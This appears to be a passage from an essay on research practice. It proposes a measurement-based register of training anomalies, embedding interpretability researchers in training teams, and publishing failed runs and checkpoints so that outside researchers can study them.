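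A register would work better if it described anomalies by measurements instead of names. An entry might record that one coordinate exceeds 1,000 on the first token from the second layer onwards. Someone who knew this as a massive activation and someone who knew it as an overflow could then find the same entry. Engineers could keep out most bugs by checking the hardware, software and data before adding an anomaly. Somebody would also have to be responsible for reading the register, or it would become another unused log.

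Placing an interpretability researcher on a training team would help with problems that are hard to write down. The researcher would have the right permissions, hear about failures while the checkpoints still existed, and know which failures could affect interpretability tools. A few months during a major run might be enough, and would cost less than a permanent position.

Publishing failed runs would do the most for people outside the labs, but only if someone studies the runs. Open projects could pair each failure with a specific question, such as which layer's activations grew first, and release a checkpoint from just before the failure.

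Apparently no one has published a test of any of these remedies. A lab could try the notes for a year and count how many of them interpretability researchers read, how many led to an experiment, and how many of those experiments found a mechanism.
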